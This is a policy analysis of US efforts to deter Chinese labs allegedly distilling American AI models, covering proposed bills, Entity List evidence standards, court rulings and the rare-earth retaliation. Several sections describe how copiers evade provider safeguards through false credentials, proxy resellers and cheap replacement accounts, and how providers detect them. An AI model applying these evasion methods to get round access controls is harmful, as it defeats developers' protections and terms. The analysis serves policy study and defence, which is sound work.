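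Anthropic was still releasing version 4 models in February 2026, so Fable 5 must have come out after the accusation. It was available by July 22, when Kratsios accused Moonshot of copying it (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) mentions a June letter from the Commerce Department about Anthropic's Fable models, which would put the release somewhat earlier if the report is correct.

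The News International's *US accuses China's Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic Fable* (2026) gave July 27 as the expected date for Kimi K3's public release. Moonshot would therefore have copied Fable 5 within about five months of Anthropic's accusation. If Fable 5 came out in June, Moonshot would have had less than two months to collect and use the data. That is probably too short to train a large model from scratch, but it could be enough for the later stages of training.

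The dates are therefore consistent with the allegation. However, researchers quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) said evidence was lacking. The agencies also date DeepSeek's copying of one Claude model to before that model was released.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an effort to extract its models' hidden reasoning that began in the first week of July. Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, reports that OpenAI blamed Moonshot. If OpenAI is right, Moonshot was copying a second American developer's models more than four months after Anthropic had named it.

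These allegations suggest that a public accusation by a competitor isn't enough to stop a company. But Moonshot might have copied more without the accusation. Anthropic counted 3.4 million exchanges before its February announcement, and the agencies give no separate count for Fable 5.

Moonshot also had little reason to expect a penalty, because BIS's pause in adding names to the Entity List lasted until at least late June. A company that had just seen BIS list a competitor for distillation might have behaved differently.

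### What would the Attackers List do?

The *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283), a U.S. House bill, would create a public "AI Model Extraction Attackers List." Its sponsors, Republican congressmen Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar, originally wanted the State Department to compile the list, but the House Foreign Affairs Committee gave the job to the Commerce Department, which would consult the other agencies that handle export policy.

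The department would have 180 days after the bill became law to assess which foreign companies had carried out "model extraction attacks". The term means copying a closed model's capabilities without permission, to build or improve another model, by any of these methods:

- evading access controls, such as a block on users in China
- using false or unauthorised credentials
- breaking terms of service that forbid using the model's answers for this purpose

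Officials could infer a company's purpose from the pattern of its queries. They would list anyone they found to have conducted or directed an attack in the past year. The department would publish the list for up to five years. China and Russia are the main targets, but the definitions also cover attackers from other foreign countries, so a French developer could be listed.

The assessment would also identify proxy services, but the list covers only those that conduct or direct attacks, so a service that merely sold the accounts might stay off it. This seems like a weakness, because proxy services may be easier to deter than developers. They sell access to American models as a business, and some probably need foreign payment companies too.

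A company on the Attackers List would not automatically go on the Entity List. Within 210 days of the bill becoming law, the End-User Review Committee would have to vote on whether to add the attackers, the proxy services and any affiliates they own at least 50% of. Adding them would take a majority vote, as it does now.

Read literally, the bill requires this vote only for attacks after the initial assessment. If the assessment took the full 180 days, the vote would cover only attacks in the next 30 days. This would give companies a reason to stop, since their earlier copying wouldn't trigger a vote. But Congress may not have intended such a short period. BIS could still list a company for earlier conduct under its existing powers.

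The President could also block the assets of any company that the assessments identified. Like a listing on the Treasury's SDN List, this would make it illegal for Americans to sell the company access to a chatbot. But the President wouldn't have to use this power, and blocking a company's assets wouldn't identify the person behind a false account.

The bill protects only closed models. The agencies' list of models that Moonshot allegedly distilled includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model. Neither the bill nor a ban on Moonshot's accounts would stop Moonshot from downloading it.

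### Where do the bills stand?

In August 2026, two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced a similar bill, the BLADE Act. It would direct the government to expose the foreign companies responsible, according to Senator Bill Hagerty's office (*Hagerty, Colleagues Introduce the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act*, 2026). A bipartisan House bill that Johnson reported on in October relies instead on voluntary standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

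| Bill | Public naming | Penalties | Help for developers | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 8283 | Attackers List | Required vote on Entity listing, optional asset blocking | Confidential reporting to the government, published guidance | House committee approved it 43–0 in April |
| BLADE Act | Public exposure of those responsible | Optional export controls and financial sanctions | Work with industry on detection | Introduced in the Senate in August |
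| AI Cyber Defense Act | NIST could designate "entities of concern" | None | Voluntary standards for preventing distillation | Announced in the House in October |

None of these bills appears to have become law by early December. Congress could still pass one as part of the annual defence bill. In June, Huizenga proposed adding the text of H.R. 8283 to that bill (*Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026), but it is unclear whether the House agreed. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*, 2026).

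On December 3, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee and co-sponsors the BLADE Act, approved adding three export-control bills to the final version. According to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, the most important would impose a country-wide control, banning sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Neither distillation bill is known to be among the three, though Congress had not yet released the final text.

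### The case for listing the copiers

Supporters of listing the accused companies argue that copying is profitable and carries almost no risk. IAPS points out that the companies presumably knew they were breaking the terms of service. It recommends that the End-User Review Committee consider adding them to the Entity List, partly to warn chip distributors and cloud companies against dealing with them.

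Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) proposes increasing the pressure in stages. BIS would first list DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, so they could no longer get case-by-case review for some Nvidia chips. The President would then stop American cloud companies from renting them computing power for training, and could sanction the individuals and proxy services involved. If the copying continued, he would block the companies' assets. At each stage, the government would offer relief to a company that verifiably stopped copying.

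This last condition matters because a threat works only if stopping helps the company. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) argues that H.R. 8283 leaves room to bargain because it allows the President to impose sanctions but doesn't require it. The Entity List is less suited to bargaining because removal takes a unanimous vote. Moonshot would also find it hard to prove that it had stopped using accounts it had never admitted to having.

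IAPS also suggests using a 2022 law against the theft of trade secrets, which requires the President to impose at least five of 12 possible sanctions on serious offenders. Just Security prefers other powers because it is unclear whether a model's answers count as trade secrets. In its follow-up memo, IAPS asks Congress to settle the question by treating these attacks as trade-secret theft. It also wants Congress to bar federal agencies from using the accused companies' models, so the companies would lose some customers even if the ban didn't stop the copying.

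### The case for changing the bill

In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Maldonado supports H.R. 8283 but wants four changes. The most important is a narrower definition of an attack. Under the bill's current definition, breaking a company's terms of service can be enough, so the company helps decide what the government may punish. A foreign academic who trained a small model on a chatbot's answers could count as an attacker. Maldonado would require both deliberate account fraud and a systematic effort to extract capabilities.

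Maldonado also wants the government to publish a summary of the evidence against each company, protect open-source development and security research, and explain how its own use of distillation differs from what it would punish. These changes would make the list fairer and might make it a better deterrent, since companies would have a clearer idea of what to avoid.

Industry groups have pointed to the cost of compliance. Just Security accepts that a listing would give cloud companies more screening work, and that asset blocking would raise difficult questions for American firms that use Chinese open-weight models. For example, a firm that built a product on Kimi would need to know whether it could keep using the model.

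Even a severe penalty might come too late, because once a developer has released a model's weights, other companies can download the model and train their own on its answers. An analysis by the Research Institute for Democracy, Society and Emerging Technology, cited by Just Security, found that capabilities were spreading among Chinese developers this way and through published techniques. Blacklisting Moonshot wouldn't take Kimi K3 away from a competitor that already had a copy.

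### Would it work better to restrict access?

Identity checks and account closures work on the queries themselves, and neither requires proof that Moonshot was behind them. But closing accounts achieves little if new ones are cheap. Anthropic found that proxy services quickly replaced the accounts it banned. A copier's cost depends on how long each account lasts:

accounts needed = total queries ÷ (queries per account per day × days before closure)

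Suppose a developer wants 3.4 million answers, the number Anthropic attributed to Moonshot, and each account can safely send 100 queries a day. The table shows what the accounts would cost if identity checks raised the price of a false account from $2 to $50. All figures except the 3.4 million are invented.

| Days before closure | Accounts needed | Cost at $2 each | Cost at $50 each |
|---|---|---|---|
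| 7 | about 4,900 | $9,700 | $243,000 |
| 1 | 34,000 | $68,000 | $1.7 million |

Each measure raises the cost on its own, but together they raise it 175-fold. A frontier developer could still afford $1.7 million, though it might struggle to find 34,000 convincing identities. Copiers had often exploited accounts for schools, start-ups and security researchers, and Anthropic has since tightened its checks on those accounts.

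Sharing information should help developers close copiers' accounts faster. The three agencies describe copiers that switch automatically to another provider when one blocks them. If Anthropic could immediately tell OpenAI which payment details and network addresses a proxy service used, the service would have to replace those too. But American developers are competitors, and their lawyers worry about antitrust law. According to Just Security, Bloomberg reported in April that developers were still sharing little information about distillation because of this worry. Just Security wants the government to issue guidance and Congress to protect this kind of cooperation.

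The agencies also recommend subtly changing the answers that suspected copiers receive, so that a model trained on those answers improves less. This could work even when an account stays open. It could also harm a legitimate customer whose heavy use looks suspicious, and that customer might never find out why the answers were bad.

There is some evidence that these defences slow developers down. The anonymous source who described the delay to Zhipu's GLM-5.5 blamed it partly on American companies' measures against distillation. This single account is weak evidence, but there is no similar report of a model being delayed because its developer was named.

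Public naming can still help if it comes with useful technical details. The September advisory told developers to look for new accounts that hit their usage limits immediately, and for subscriptions with far more use than one person would need. A cloud company could act on that advice without knowing which Chinese developer was behind the accounts.

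## How good is the evidence behind a listing?

A government needs good reason to believe that a company was responsible for copying before listing it, whereas a model provider can close a suspicious account without knowing who is using it. American law sets a fairly low standard of proof for listing, and a company's chances of getting a mistake corrected depend heavily on which list it is on.

### What does BIS have to prove?

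Under BIS regulations, officials can put a company on the Entity List if they have "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that it has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests or poses a significant risk of doing so.

American courts use a similarly worded standard for police stops. Since 1968, an officer has needed specific and articulable facts to stop someone on the street, which is much less than a prosecutor needs for a conviction. Unlike a police stop, which usually lasts minutes, an Entity listing can last for years.

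BIS listed Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese memory-chip maker, in October 2018, citing a significant risk that the company would become involved in activities that could harm national security. In a law-journal comment, *BIS Meets Loper Bright*, Moloney (2025) suggests that officials were probably worried about the future of American chipmakers. The Justice Department also prosecuted Fujian Jinhua for stealing trade secrets from Micron, an American competitor. A judge acquitted the company in 2024, but the acquittal didn't take it off the list. The two decisions are compatible because prosecutors had to prove a past crime beyond reasonable doubt, while BIS needed only reasonable cause to fear a future risk.

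BIS publishes very little of its evidence. It accused Zhipu, in a single sentence, of advancing military modernisation through AI research. The same Federal Register rule contains a more specific accusation, that Beijing Keyi Hongyuan Optoelectronics helped to develop machinery for printing advanced chips in Chinese factories. An outsider could look for signs of that work, but would find the claim about Zhipu much harder to test. BIS may have detailed evidence for that claim, but nobody can tell from the published sentence.

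### How does a company get off the Entity List?

When a listed company petitions for removal, BIS treats the End-User Review Committee's decision as the agency's final action. With most agencies, a company could then ask a court to check whether the evidence supported the decision. But Congress exempted export controls from most of the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which normally allows this kind of review.

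Changji Esquel, a textile company that BIS listed over human rights abuses in Xinjiang, sued to challenge the listing. It had to argue that BIS had exceeded the powers Congress gave it, and in 2022 a federal appeals court found that this argument would probably fail. A company can lose such a case even if BIS has its facts wrong.

Removal can take years. Moloney contrasts the committee's 30-day voting deadline with Hefei Bitland, a Chinese computer maker that spent more than four years on the list. Three other companies spent about three years on it. The committee may still have met its deadline, because the 30 days start only when the chair circulates a proposal, and a company may not have applied at once. But the committee does seem short of staff. Moloney found only three people listed for it in a BIS directory from 2022, although the member agencies have many more experts.

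Removal from the list doesn't necessarily mean that the original evidence was wrong. The rule that added Zhipu also removed three Indian nuclear organisations. BIS explained the removals at much greater length than Zhipu's addition, and justified them mainly as a way to increase energy cooperation with India.

### Why did Xiaomi win and Hesai lose?

Courts review whether the Pentagon had "substantial evidence" for a listing, which means only enough for a reasonable person to accept the conclusion. They are also especially reluctant to overrule officials on national security, but companies have still won several cases.

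| Company | Ruling | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi (phones) | March 2021 | Won a temporary block on its listing |
| Luokung (digital maps) | May 2021 | Won a temporary block on its listing |
| Hesai (laser sensors) | July 2025 | Lost |
| DJI (drones) | September 2025 | Lost |
| WuXi AppTec (drug research) | August 7, 2026 | Won a temporary block on its listing |
| DJI, on appeal | August 14, 2026 | Partly won; case returned to the lower court |
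| Hesai, on appeal | August 18, 2026 | Won; case returned to the lower court |

Xiaomi and Luokung challenged an older list, which also barred Americans from investing in the companies on it. The Pentagon's main evidence against Xiaomi was the company's work on 5G and AI and a state award to its founder, Lei Jun. Judge Rudolph Contreras found this evidence weak because many consumer electronics companies work on 5G and AI, and hundreds of other entrepreneurs had received the award. He also held that a company was "affiliated" with China's military only if the two had common owners or one effectively controlled the other. Luokung won before the same judge for similar reasons.

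Hesai and DJI faced a broader law, Section 1260H, which also covers "military-civil fusion contributors", including companies that knowingly receive help from certain Chinese state technology programmes. The Pentagon also replaced its first Hesai decision during the lawsuit, after receiving more information. Judge Paul Friedman ruled against both companies in 2025. Hesai complained that it had received no proper hearing, but Friedman found that this had not harmed its case. MLex's *Hesai Technology denied judgment against US DOD in APA case* (2025) reports that he noted Hesai had already sent the Pentagon two letters disputing the main accusations.

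Congress later made it even easier to list a company. Since December 2024, "affiliated with" has meant "in close formal or informal association", which is much looser than Contreras's definition. The same amendment requires the Pentagon to publish a justification for each company on the list.

### What changed in August 2026?

The WuXi AppTec case shows how little a published justification may reveal. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *WuXi AppTec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), the Pentagon gave a single sentence, which accused the company of indirect ownership by one Chinese state body and indirect affiliation with another and with the army. WuXi saw the internal report behind this sentence only after it sued. The report relied on:

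- a 5.32% stake held through a fund linked to a state-owned aircraft maker
- five studies, or sets of studies, with universities that a defence agency supervises
- one study that a WuXi subsidiary carried out with a military hospital

Chief Judge James Boasberg blocked the listing while the case continues. Ropes & Gray (2026), a law firm, reports that he found all three reasons factually deficient. By the time he blocked the listing, customers and suppliers had cancelled contracts with WuXi.

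WuXi had tried to correct the Pentagon before being listed. It met officials in November 2025 to explain its ownership, but didn't know that the deputy defence secretary had told Congress a month earlier that the company belonged on the list. A meeting like this is a poor substitute for a hearing, because a company can't answer evidence it hasn't seen.

A week after the WuXi ruling, the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) decided DJI's appeal in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (2026). The decision shows how low the standard of substantial evidence can be. The Pentagon relied on a news article reporting that China's planning agency had recognised DJI as one of 1,636 "National Enterprise Technology Centers", and that such centres enjoyed subsidies and tax breaks. DJI denied receiving any help through this programme, but the judges held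 that the Pentagon could reasonably infer from the article that it had.

But the Pentagon had also concluded that DJI contributed to China's defence industry, and had blacked out its entire explanation. Friedman had upheld this conclusion using arguments from the government's lawyers and other parts of the report. The appeals court ruled that a judge can't invent reasons for an agency, and told Friedman to reconsider. He may now examine the secret explanation.

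Hesai won a more general right when the D.C. Circuit ruled in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* (2026) that the Pentagon must show a company the unclassified evidence and let it reply before listing it. DJI had also asked for advance notice, but it lost because it argued that the listing had largely shut it out of its business, even though it still dominated the drone market. Hesai argued that the listing damaged its reputation and barred it from government contracts, which was enough to entitle it to notice.

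The government said that advance notice would let companies hide their ties by moving assets into new businesses. That worry is reasonable, given how some listed companies have behaved, but the judges wanted specific reasons to expect this from Hesai, a publicly traded company that already knew the Pentagon was watching it. They didn't decide whether the evidence against Hesai was good enough, so the Pentagon could list the company again if it followed the correct procedure.

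A federal judge has also ruled for Alibaba, holding in October 2026 that the government can't deny companies Pentagon contracts simply because they share lobbyists with Alibaba, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's Alibaba wins court ruling over Pentagon ban* (2026). Alibaba had reportedly dropped dozens of lobbyists after the Pentagon listed it in June. The ruling removes one of the main consequences of that listing, but it doesn't settle whether Alibaba has the military ties the Pentagon alleges.

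These cases don't show that most listings are badly supported, because suing is expensive and companies with strong cases are more likely to do it. The rulings are also of little help to Zhipu, because a court can't normally review the evidence for an Entity listing. Zhipu could still claim that BIS violated its constitutional right to a fair procedure, but American courts generally grant that right only to foreign companies with property or a substantial presence in the United States.

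### What can a provider see?

An accusation of distillation can involve three claims that each need different evidence: that someone collected a model's answers in bulk, that a particular company controlled the accounts used, and that this company trained its own model on the answers.

The provider is in the best position to prove bulk collection because it can see each account's queries, query times, payment details and network addresses. If thousands of accounts send nearly identical prompts and share a few payment cards, they are probably working together.

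Connecting the accounts to a company is harder. Anthropic said in February that details attached to some requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. That is strong evidence if the match is correct and nobody was impersonating them. Anthropic also said that MiniMax redirected nearly half its queries to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. This is weaker evidence, since many ordinary customers also switch to a better model as soon as they can.

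Intermediaries hide much of this information. The NSA, CISA and FBI advisory of September 2026 describes services that pass requests to several providers and automatically obscure who sent them. When requests come through a proxy service, the provider may see only the reseller's accounts. If a reseller serves both a Moonshot engineer and a student in Shanghai doing homework, their queries may arrive through the same account. The reseller may know who they are, but it has no reason to tell an American company.

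The provider can't see what a company does with the answers it receives. The company might use them for training, or only to compare its own model with the provider's. An intelligence agency might find out which by intercepting messages or recruiting an employee, but other outsiders can usually examine only the finished model.

As introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, H.R. 8283, a bill on model theft, would let officials fill some of these gaps by inferring a user's purpose from "the volume, structure, pattern, coordination, or timing of the querying activity". They could also consider whether the queries fitted another model's development timeline.

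Officials have to rely on some inference because copiers don't disclose what they are doing. But companies that test chatbots also send huge numbers of coordinated queries, and Chinese developers release models so often that almost any burst of queries would coincide with work on one of them. The clause also only helps officials decide why someone sent the queries, so they would still have to prove who sent them.

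Much of the evidence would come from the accused companies' competitors. The bill requires officials to consult the owners of the copied models, and forbids officials to publish an owner's confidential information without permission. An American developer could therefore help get a rival listed without making its evidence public.

### Can similar answers prove copying?

A model trained on Claude's answers may pick up Claude's favourite phrases, its way of organising an argument or even its name. Researchers can look for these traces without access to anyone's accounts. The University of Virginia's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* (2025) suggests training new models on the answers of several known teacher models, then measuring which traces each teacher leaves. Investigators could compare these traces with those found in a suspected copy.

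But similar answers can have other causes. The internet contains a great deal of text written by chatbots, so a developer can train on ChatGPT's answers without querying ChatGPT. The developer may also have used an open-weight model that someone else had distilled. Two developers can also independently produce models that give similar answers if they use the same public data and reward the same style.

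Suppose that 80% of models distilled from Claude use a certain phrase, and that 40% of other models do too. If investigators thought there was a 50% chance that a model was distilled from Claude, finding the phrase should raise their estimate only to 67%. A trace that other models rarely show, such as a distinctive mistake in an obscure calculation, would be much stronger evidence.

The University of Virginia analysis concludes that DeepSeek probably used distillation, but that certainty is most likely impossible. It also found that DeepSeek's results were consistent with the hardware it said it had used, and found no technical evidence that it had evaded export controls. But it is very difficult to tell from a finished model which chips trained it, so the analysis suggests looking at power consumption, materials and staffing instead.

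### How reliable is the September advisory?

The advisory is unusually specific about which American models each Chinese company allegedly copied. But its section on who was responsible contains no query logs, account numbers or sample prompts, and doesn't explain how the agencies connected the accounts to the companies. The only source it cites for DeepSeek is the company's own technical report, for the $5.6 million DeepSeek said it spent training V3. The agencies call this figure misleading because it leaves out the true cost of distilled data. DeepSeek's report had already stated that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments, including those on data.

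The advisory also claims that DeepSeek distilled 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but several of those models came out too late to have been used in that training.

| Date | American models on the list | DeepSeek models |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | – | V3 |
| January 2025 | – | R1 |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 | – |
| May 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Last public update of R1 |
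| July 2025 | Grok 4 | – |
| August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 | V3.1 |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | V3.2-Exp |
| December 2025 | – | V3.2 |

GPT-5 came out on August 7, 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on September 29, so DeepSeek could not have used either by mid-2025 or for any released version of R1. At most three of the 12 models existed when the original R1 came out in January 2025, counting "GPT-4 Mini" as GPT-4o mini. OpenAI has never released models called GPT-4 Mini or GPT-4 Nano.

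The most charitable explanation is that the agencies counted every later version of V3 as the same model and wrote "mid-2025" when they meant the end of the year, perhaps after combining several reports. DeepSeek could have used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for V3.2, which it released in December 2025. But this explanation doesn't support the agencies' criticism of the $5.6 million figure, because that figure applied only to the original V3.

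The mistakes don't clear DeepSeek. OpenAI and Anthropic separately made similar accusations. Toner, a researcher and former OpenAI board member, told a Senate committee in April of "strong evidence" that Chinese companies were distilling American models (Toner, 2026). But the dates suggest that nobody checked the advisory carefully against public information, which makes it harder to trust the parts that outsiders can't check.

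The agencies don't appear to have corrected the dates. Published criticism has mostly concerned other parts of the advisory. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that the agencies said the Chinese government "likely" knew about the copying but did not accuse Beijing of directing it.

The word "distillation" can also make the evidence sound stronger than it is, because proof that a company used distillation does not show that it used false accounts. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* accepts that some Chinese laboratories break into or manipulate American services, but warns that the term "distillation attack" associates this behaviour with an ordinary research technique.

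### How many innocent accounts would a good test flag?

Even an accurate test can be wrong about most of the accounts it flags if few users are copying. As an illustration, suppose that a provider has 10,000 heavy accounts, of which 100 are extracting answers to train another model. A test catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the rest:

- correct flags: 100 × 0.9 = 90
- wrong flags: 9,900 × 0.02 = 198

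The test flags 288 accounts, and only 31% of them are guilty. The result depends heavily on how common copying is:

| Accounts extracting answers, out of 10,000 | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flagged accounts that are guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 200 | 4% |
| 100 | 90 | 198 | 31% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 180 | 83% |

A second, equally accurate test would help a great deal if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. Together, the tests would flag 81 guilty accounts and about four innocent ones twice, so 95% of the accounts flagged by both would be guilty. In practice, though, both tests might flag the same innocent customers, such as researchers who send thousands of automated queries.

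A 31% chance of guilt may justify asking an account's owner for identification, because the provider can easily reverse that decision, but it would be a weak basis for listing a company.

The accusations against Chinese developers involve many accounts, so a few wrong flags wouldn't undermine them. Misidentifying who controls a whole network is a greater danger. If investigators attribute a reseller's accounts to its largest customer, they could blame the wrong company for thousands of accounts, and finding more accounts would only make them more confident.

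### Is weak public evidence good enough?

Defenders of listings reasonably reply that the agencies hold classified evidence. An intercepted message between engineers could prove far more than any pattern of queries, and publishing it might expose the source. Defenders also argue, reasonably, that a listing is meant to prevent harm rather than punish a crime, so officials shouldn't have to wait for the proof a criminal court would require.

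The argument about prevention can be written as a simple rule. Let B be the benefit of listing a guilty company and C the harm of listing an innocent one. Listing is worthwhile if:

probability of guilt > C ÷ (B + C)

If the benefit of listing a guilty company is four times the harm of listing an innocent one, officials should list any company that is more than 20% likely to be guilty. If the benefit is only a quarter of the harm, they should be more than 80% sure.

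Prevention is a much better reason for listing a chip smuggler than for listing a distiller, because a listing barely affects a distiller's queries. If the benefit is small, officials need better evidence to justify the harm a listing does. Deterring other companies would add to the benefit.

Secret evidence is harder to assess, and it may be much better than the public evidence or no better. In WuXi's case, the internal report contained more detail than the published sentence but didn't persuade the judge. Under Section 1260H, the government can show classified evidence to a judge without showing it to the company, so someone outside the Pentagon can check it, but an Entity listing usually gets no such check.

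### What would make a listing checkable?

Outsiders could find the wrong dates in the advisory only because the agencies had named models and given a period. BIS could publish similar details without revealing its sources:

| Claim | What BIS could publish |
|---|---|
| Someone collected a model's answers | The model, the dates, and the approximate number of accounts and queries |
| The company controlled the accounts | The kinds of evidence, such as payments or staff identities, and how confident officials are |
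| The company trained a model on the answers | The exact version of that model, and any traces found in it |

BIS should also say whether its evidence came from a competitor. Moloney recommends that it explain the facts behind each listing, cite the part of the export-control law it relied on, and report to Congress and the public every year. She also recommends extending the 30-day deadline to 60 days and hiring more staff, since a realistic deadline would be more useful to companies than one officials often miss.

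If Anthropic explained exactly how it recognised Moonshot's staff, Moonshot would avoid the same mistake next time. A reviewer with a security clearance could instead examine the original logs and publish only a conclusion about whether they supported the accusation. The reviewer would need to be independent of both the agencies and the American developers.

Advance notice is also riskier in some cases than in others. A company that learned it was about to lose access to American chips could buy several years' supply before the listing took effect, so BIS might reasonably wait until the day of the listing to show it the evidence. A company accused of distillation would gain much less from a warning, particularly if country-wide controls already stop it from buying the best chips. It might delete some records, but the American provider would still have its logs.

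## When does a listing provoke retaliation?

Better evidence would make a listing fairer, but China could still respond with restrictions of its own. On October 9, 2025, ten days after the United States extended the Entity List to thousands of subsidiaries, China announced export controls on rare earths that threatened factories around the world. The United States soon suspended its rule, and BIS added nobody to the list for more than a year. The extension may not have been the only reason for China's controls, because the two governments had several other disputes that autumn and China has responded to most listings much more mildly. If the extension did provoke the controls, American officials have good reason to hesitate before expanding the list again.

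### From the affiliates rule to the truce

The affiliates rule, which applied Entity List restrictions to companies at least 50% owned by listed companies, took effect on September 29, 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security presented it as "closing the loopholes" in export controls. It came during a tariff truce, two weeks after American and Chinese negotiators met in Madrid.

On October 9, China's commerce ministry published export controls on rare earths, 17 metals used in magnets, motors and electronics. China refines most of the world's supply. The broadest control, Announcement No. 61, would have required a Chinese licence for many foreign-made goods if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value. Officials would have reviewed case by case any exports for advanced chips or for AI with potential military uses. The next day, Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff on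 Chinese goods.

Trump and Xi agreed to a truce in Busan, South Korea, on October 30. The United States suspended the affiliates rule and China suspended its October 9 controls, each for a year. The American suspension runs from November 10, 2025, to November 9, 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). Under the same deal, the United States cut one of its tariffs by ten percentage points, both sides suspended new port fees on each other's ships, and China promised to buy American soybeans.

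When the year ended, both governments extended parts of the truce by only two months. The Bureau of Industry and Security suspended the affiliates rule until January 10, 2027, without giving a reason. It said it would consider public comments on the rule in future rule-making, so it hasn't abandoned the idea.

China's commerce ministry announced two extensions of its own on November 9, 2026, both prolonging the suspension of measures against U.S. companies. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026) covers 11 companies that China had barred from trading with or making new investments in the country. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) covers 16 companies that China had cut off from goods with both civilian and military uses.

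These extensions correspond only loosely to the American one. China imposed both sets of measures in April 2025, while responding to new American tariffs, and neither announcement mentions the rare-earth controls of October. The ministry attributed both extensions to an agreement from the eighth round of trade talks, so the affiliates rule seems to have become one part of a much larger deal.

### Did the affiliates rule cause the rare-earth controls?

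Koren and Spicher write that the rule "led to retaliation", and good evidence supports this view. China acted within ten days. Announcement No. 61 also included its own 50% rule, under which officials were to refuse most exports to companies on China's control lists and to subsidiaries those companies owned 50% or more. On October 12, the commerce ministry complained that the affiliates rule had affected thousands of Chinese companies. The two leaders then suspended both measures together.

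But China had other grievances. On September 12, two days before the Madrid talks, BIS issued *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List*, which added 32 organisations, 23 of them in China. The ministry also complained about American port fees on Chinese ships, which were due to begin on October 14. The tariff truce was due to expire on November 10, so both governments wanted leverage before their leaders met. China had also introduced export licences for some rare earths in April 2025, in response to American tariffs, and had seen how quickly foreign manufacturers ran short of them.

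The October controls also look too elaborate to have been written in ten days, eight of which were a public holiday in China. Officials had probably drafted most of the text before September 29, to use in whatever dispute came next. They may have added the 50% clause in response to the affiliates rule, or copied a principle that the US Treasury had used for years. The ministry officially gave a different reason for the controls, saying that foreign companies had passed Chinese rare earths to military users.

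The affiliates rule therefore probably influenced when China acted more than what it did. Without the rule, Beijing might have waited, or it might have announced similar controls before the summit anyway. The joint suspension doesn't settle whether the rule prompted the controls, because leaders can trade measures that had separate causes. The same deal also covered American soybeans, which had no apparent role in prompting the rare-earth controls.

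### How did Nexperia get involved?

The affiliates rule also affected Nexperia, a Dutch company that makes simple, cheap chips. A modern car contains hundreds of them. Nexperia belongs to Wingtech, a Chinese electronics company that BIS put on the Entity List in December 2024. Wingtech's listing didn't cover Nexperia at first, but the rule extended the restrictions to it, with a temporary exemption for some sales.

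On September 30, 2025, the day after the rule took effect, the Dutch government used a 1952 law to give itself power to block Nexperia's major decisions. A court in Amsterdam suspended the company's Chinese chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, the following day. On October 4, China barred Nexperia's Chinese operations from exporting their products. Nexperia finished about 70% of its chips in China, so carmakers soon ran short. Honda stopped production at a plant in Mexico, and Volkswagen warned that it might have to stop some production too.

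The timing suggests that the Dutch government acted because of the American rule, and court documents partly support this. In June, American officials had told their Dutch counterparts that Nexperia would almost certainly have to replace Zhang to get an exemption from the restrictions. But the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, denied acting under American pressure and called the timing a coincidence. His government said it feared that Zhang was moving technology and production to China. Some of Nexperia's own executives had also asked the court to remove Zhang, over business conduct unrelated to the rule.

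China imposed its export ban in direct response to the Dutch intervention, and the ban was at most an indirect response to the affiliates rule. The rule probably made the Dutch act sooner, but they might well have clashed with Zhang without it. China began to allow exports again after the Busan summit, and the Dutch government suspended its order on November 19, but a dispute between Nexperia's Dutch headquarters and its Chinese factories continued to disrupt supplies.

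When BIS listed Wingtech in 2024, it could leave Nexperia off the list and avoid a fight over European car parts. The affiliates rule removed that choice. It covered so many companies that officials can't have examined how each one's customers and host government would react.

### Why did BIS stop adding names?

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) contains 29 entries, 19 in China. These were the last additions before the pause, and they took effect on October 8, 2025, the day before China announced its rare-earth controls.

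The pause lasted until November 23, 2026, when BIS listed Megaspeed and six other companies. *US adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist amid Nvidia investigation*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, confirms that BIS had last added a name in October 2025. The gap between additions was 411 days, long enough for 11 or 12 rounds at BIS's earlier average of one every 35 days.

*DeepSeek, CXMT among Chinese firms awaiting US Entity List action*, a June 2026 Reuters report carried by Malay Mail, cites two people familiar with the matter who said the interagency committee had approved DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies for the Entity List. One of the two said at least 75 Chinese organisations that worked on AI models, advanced chips or chipmaking equipment had been through the committee. Some other companies awaiting listing had allegedly supplied Russian drones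 later recovered in Poland.

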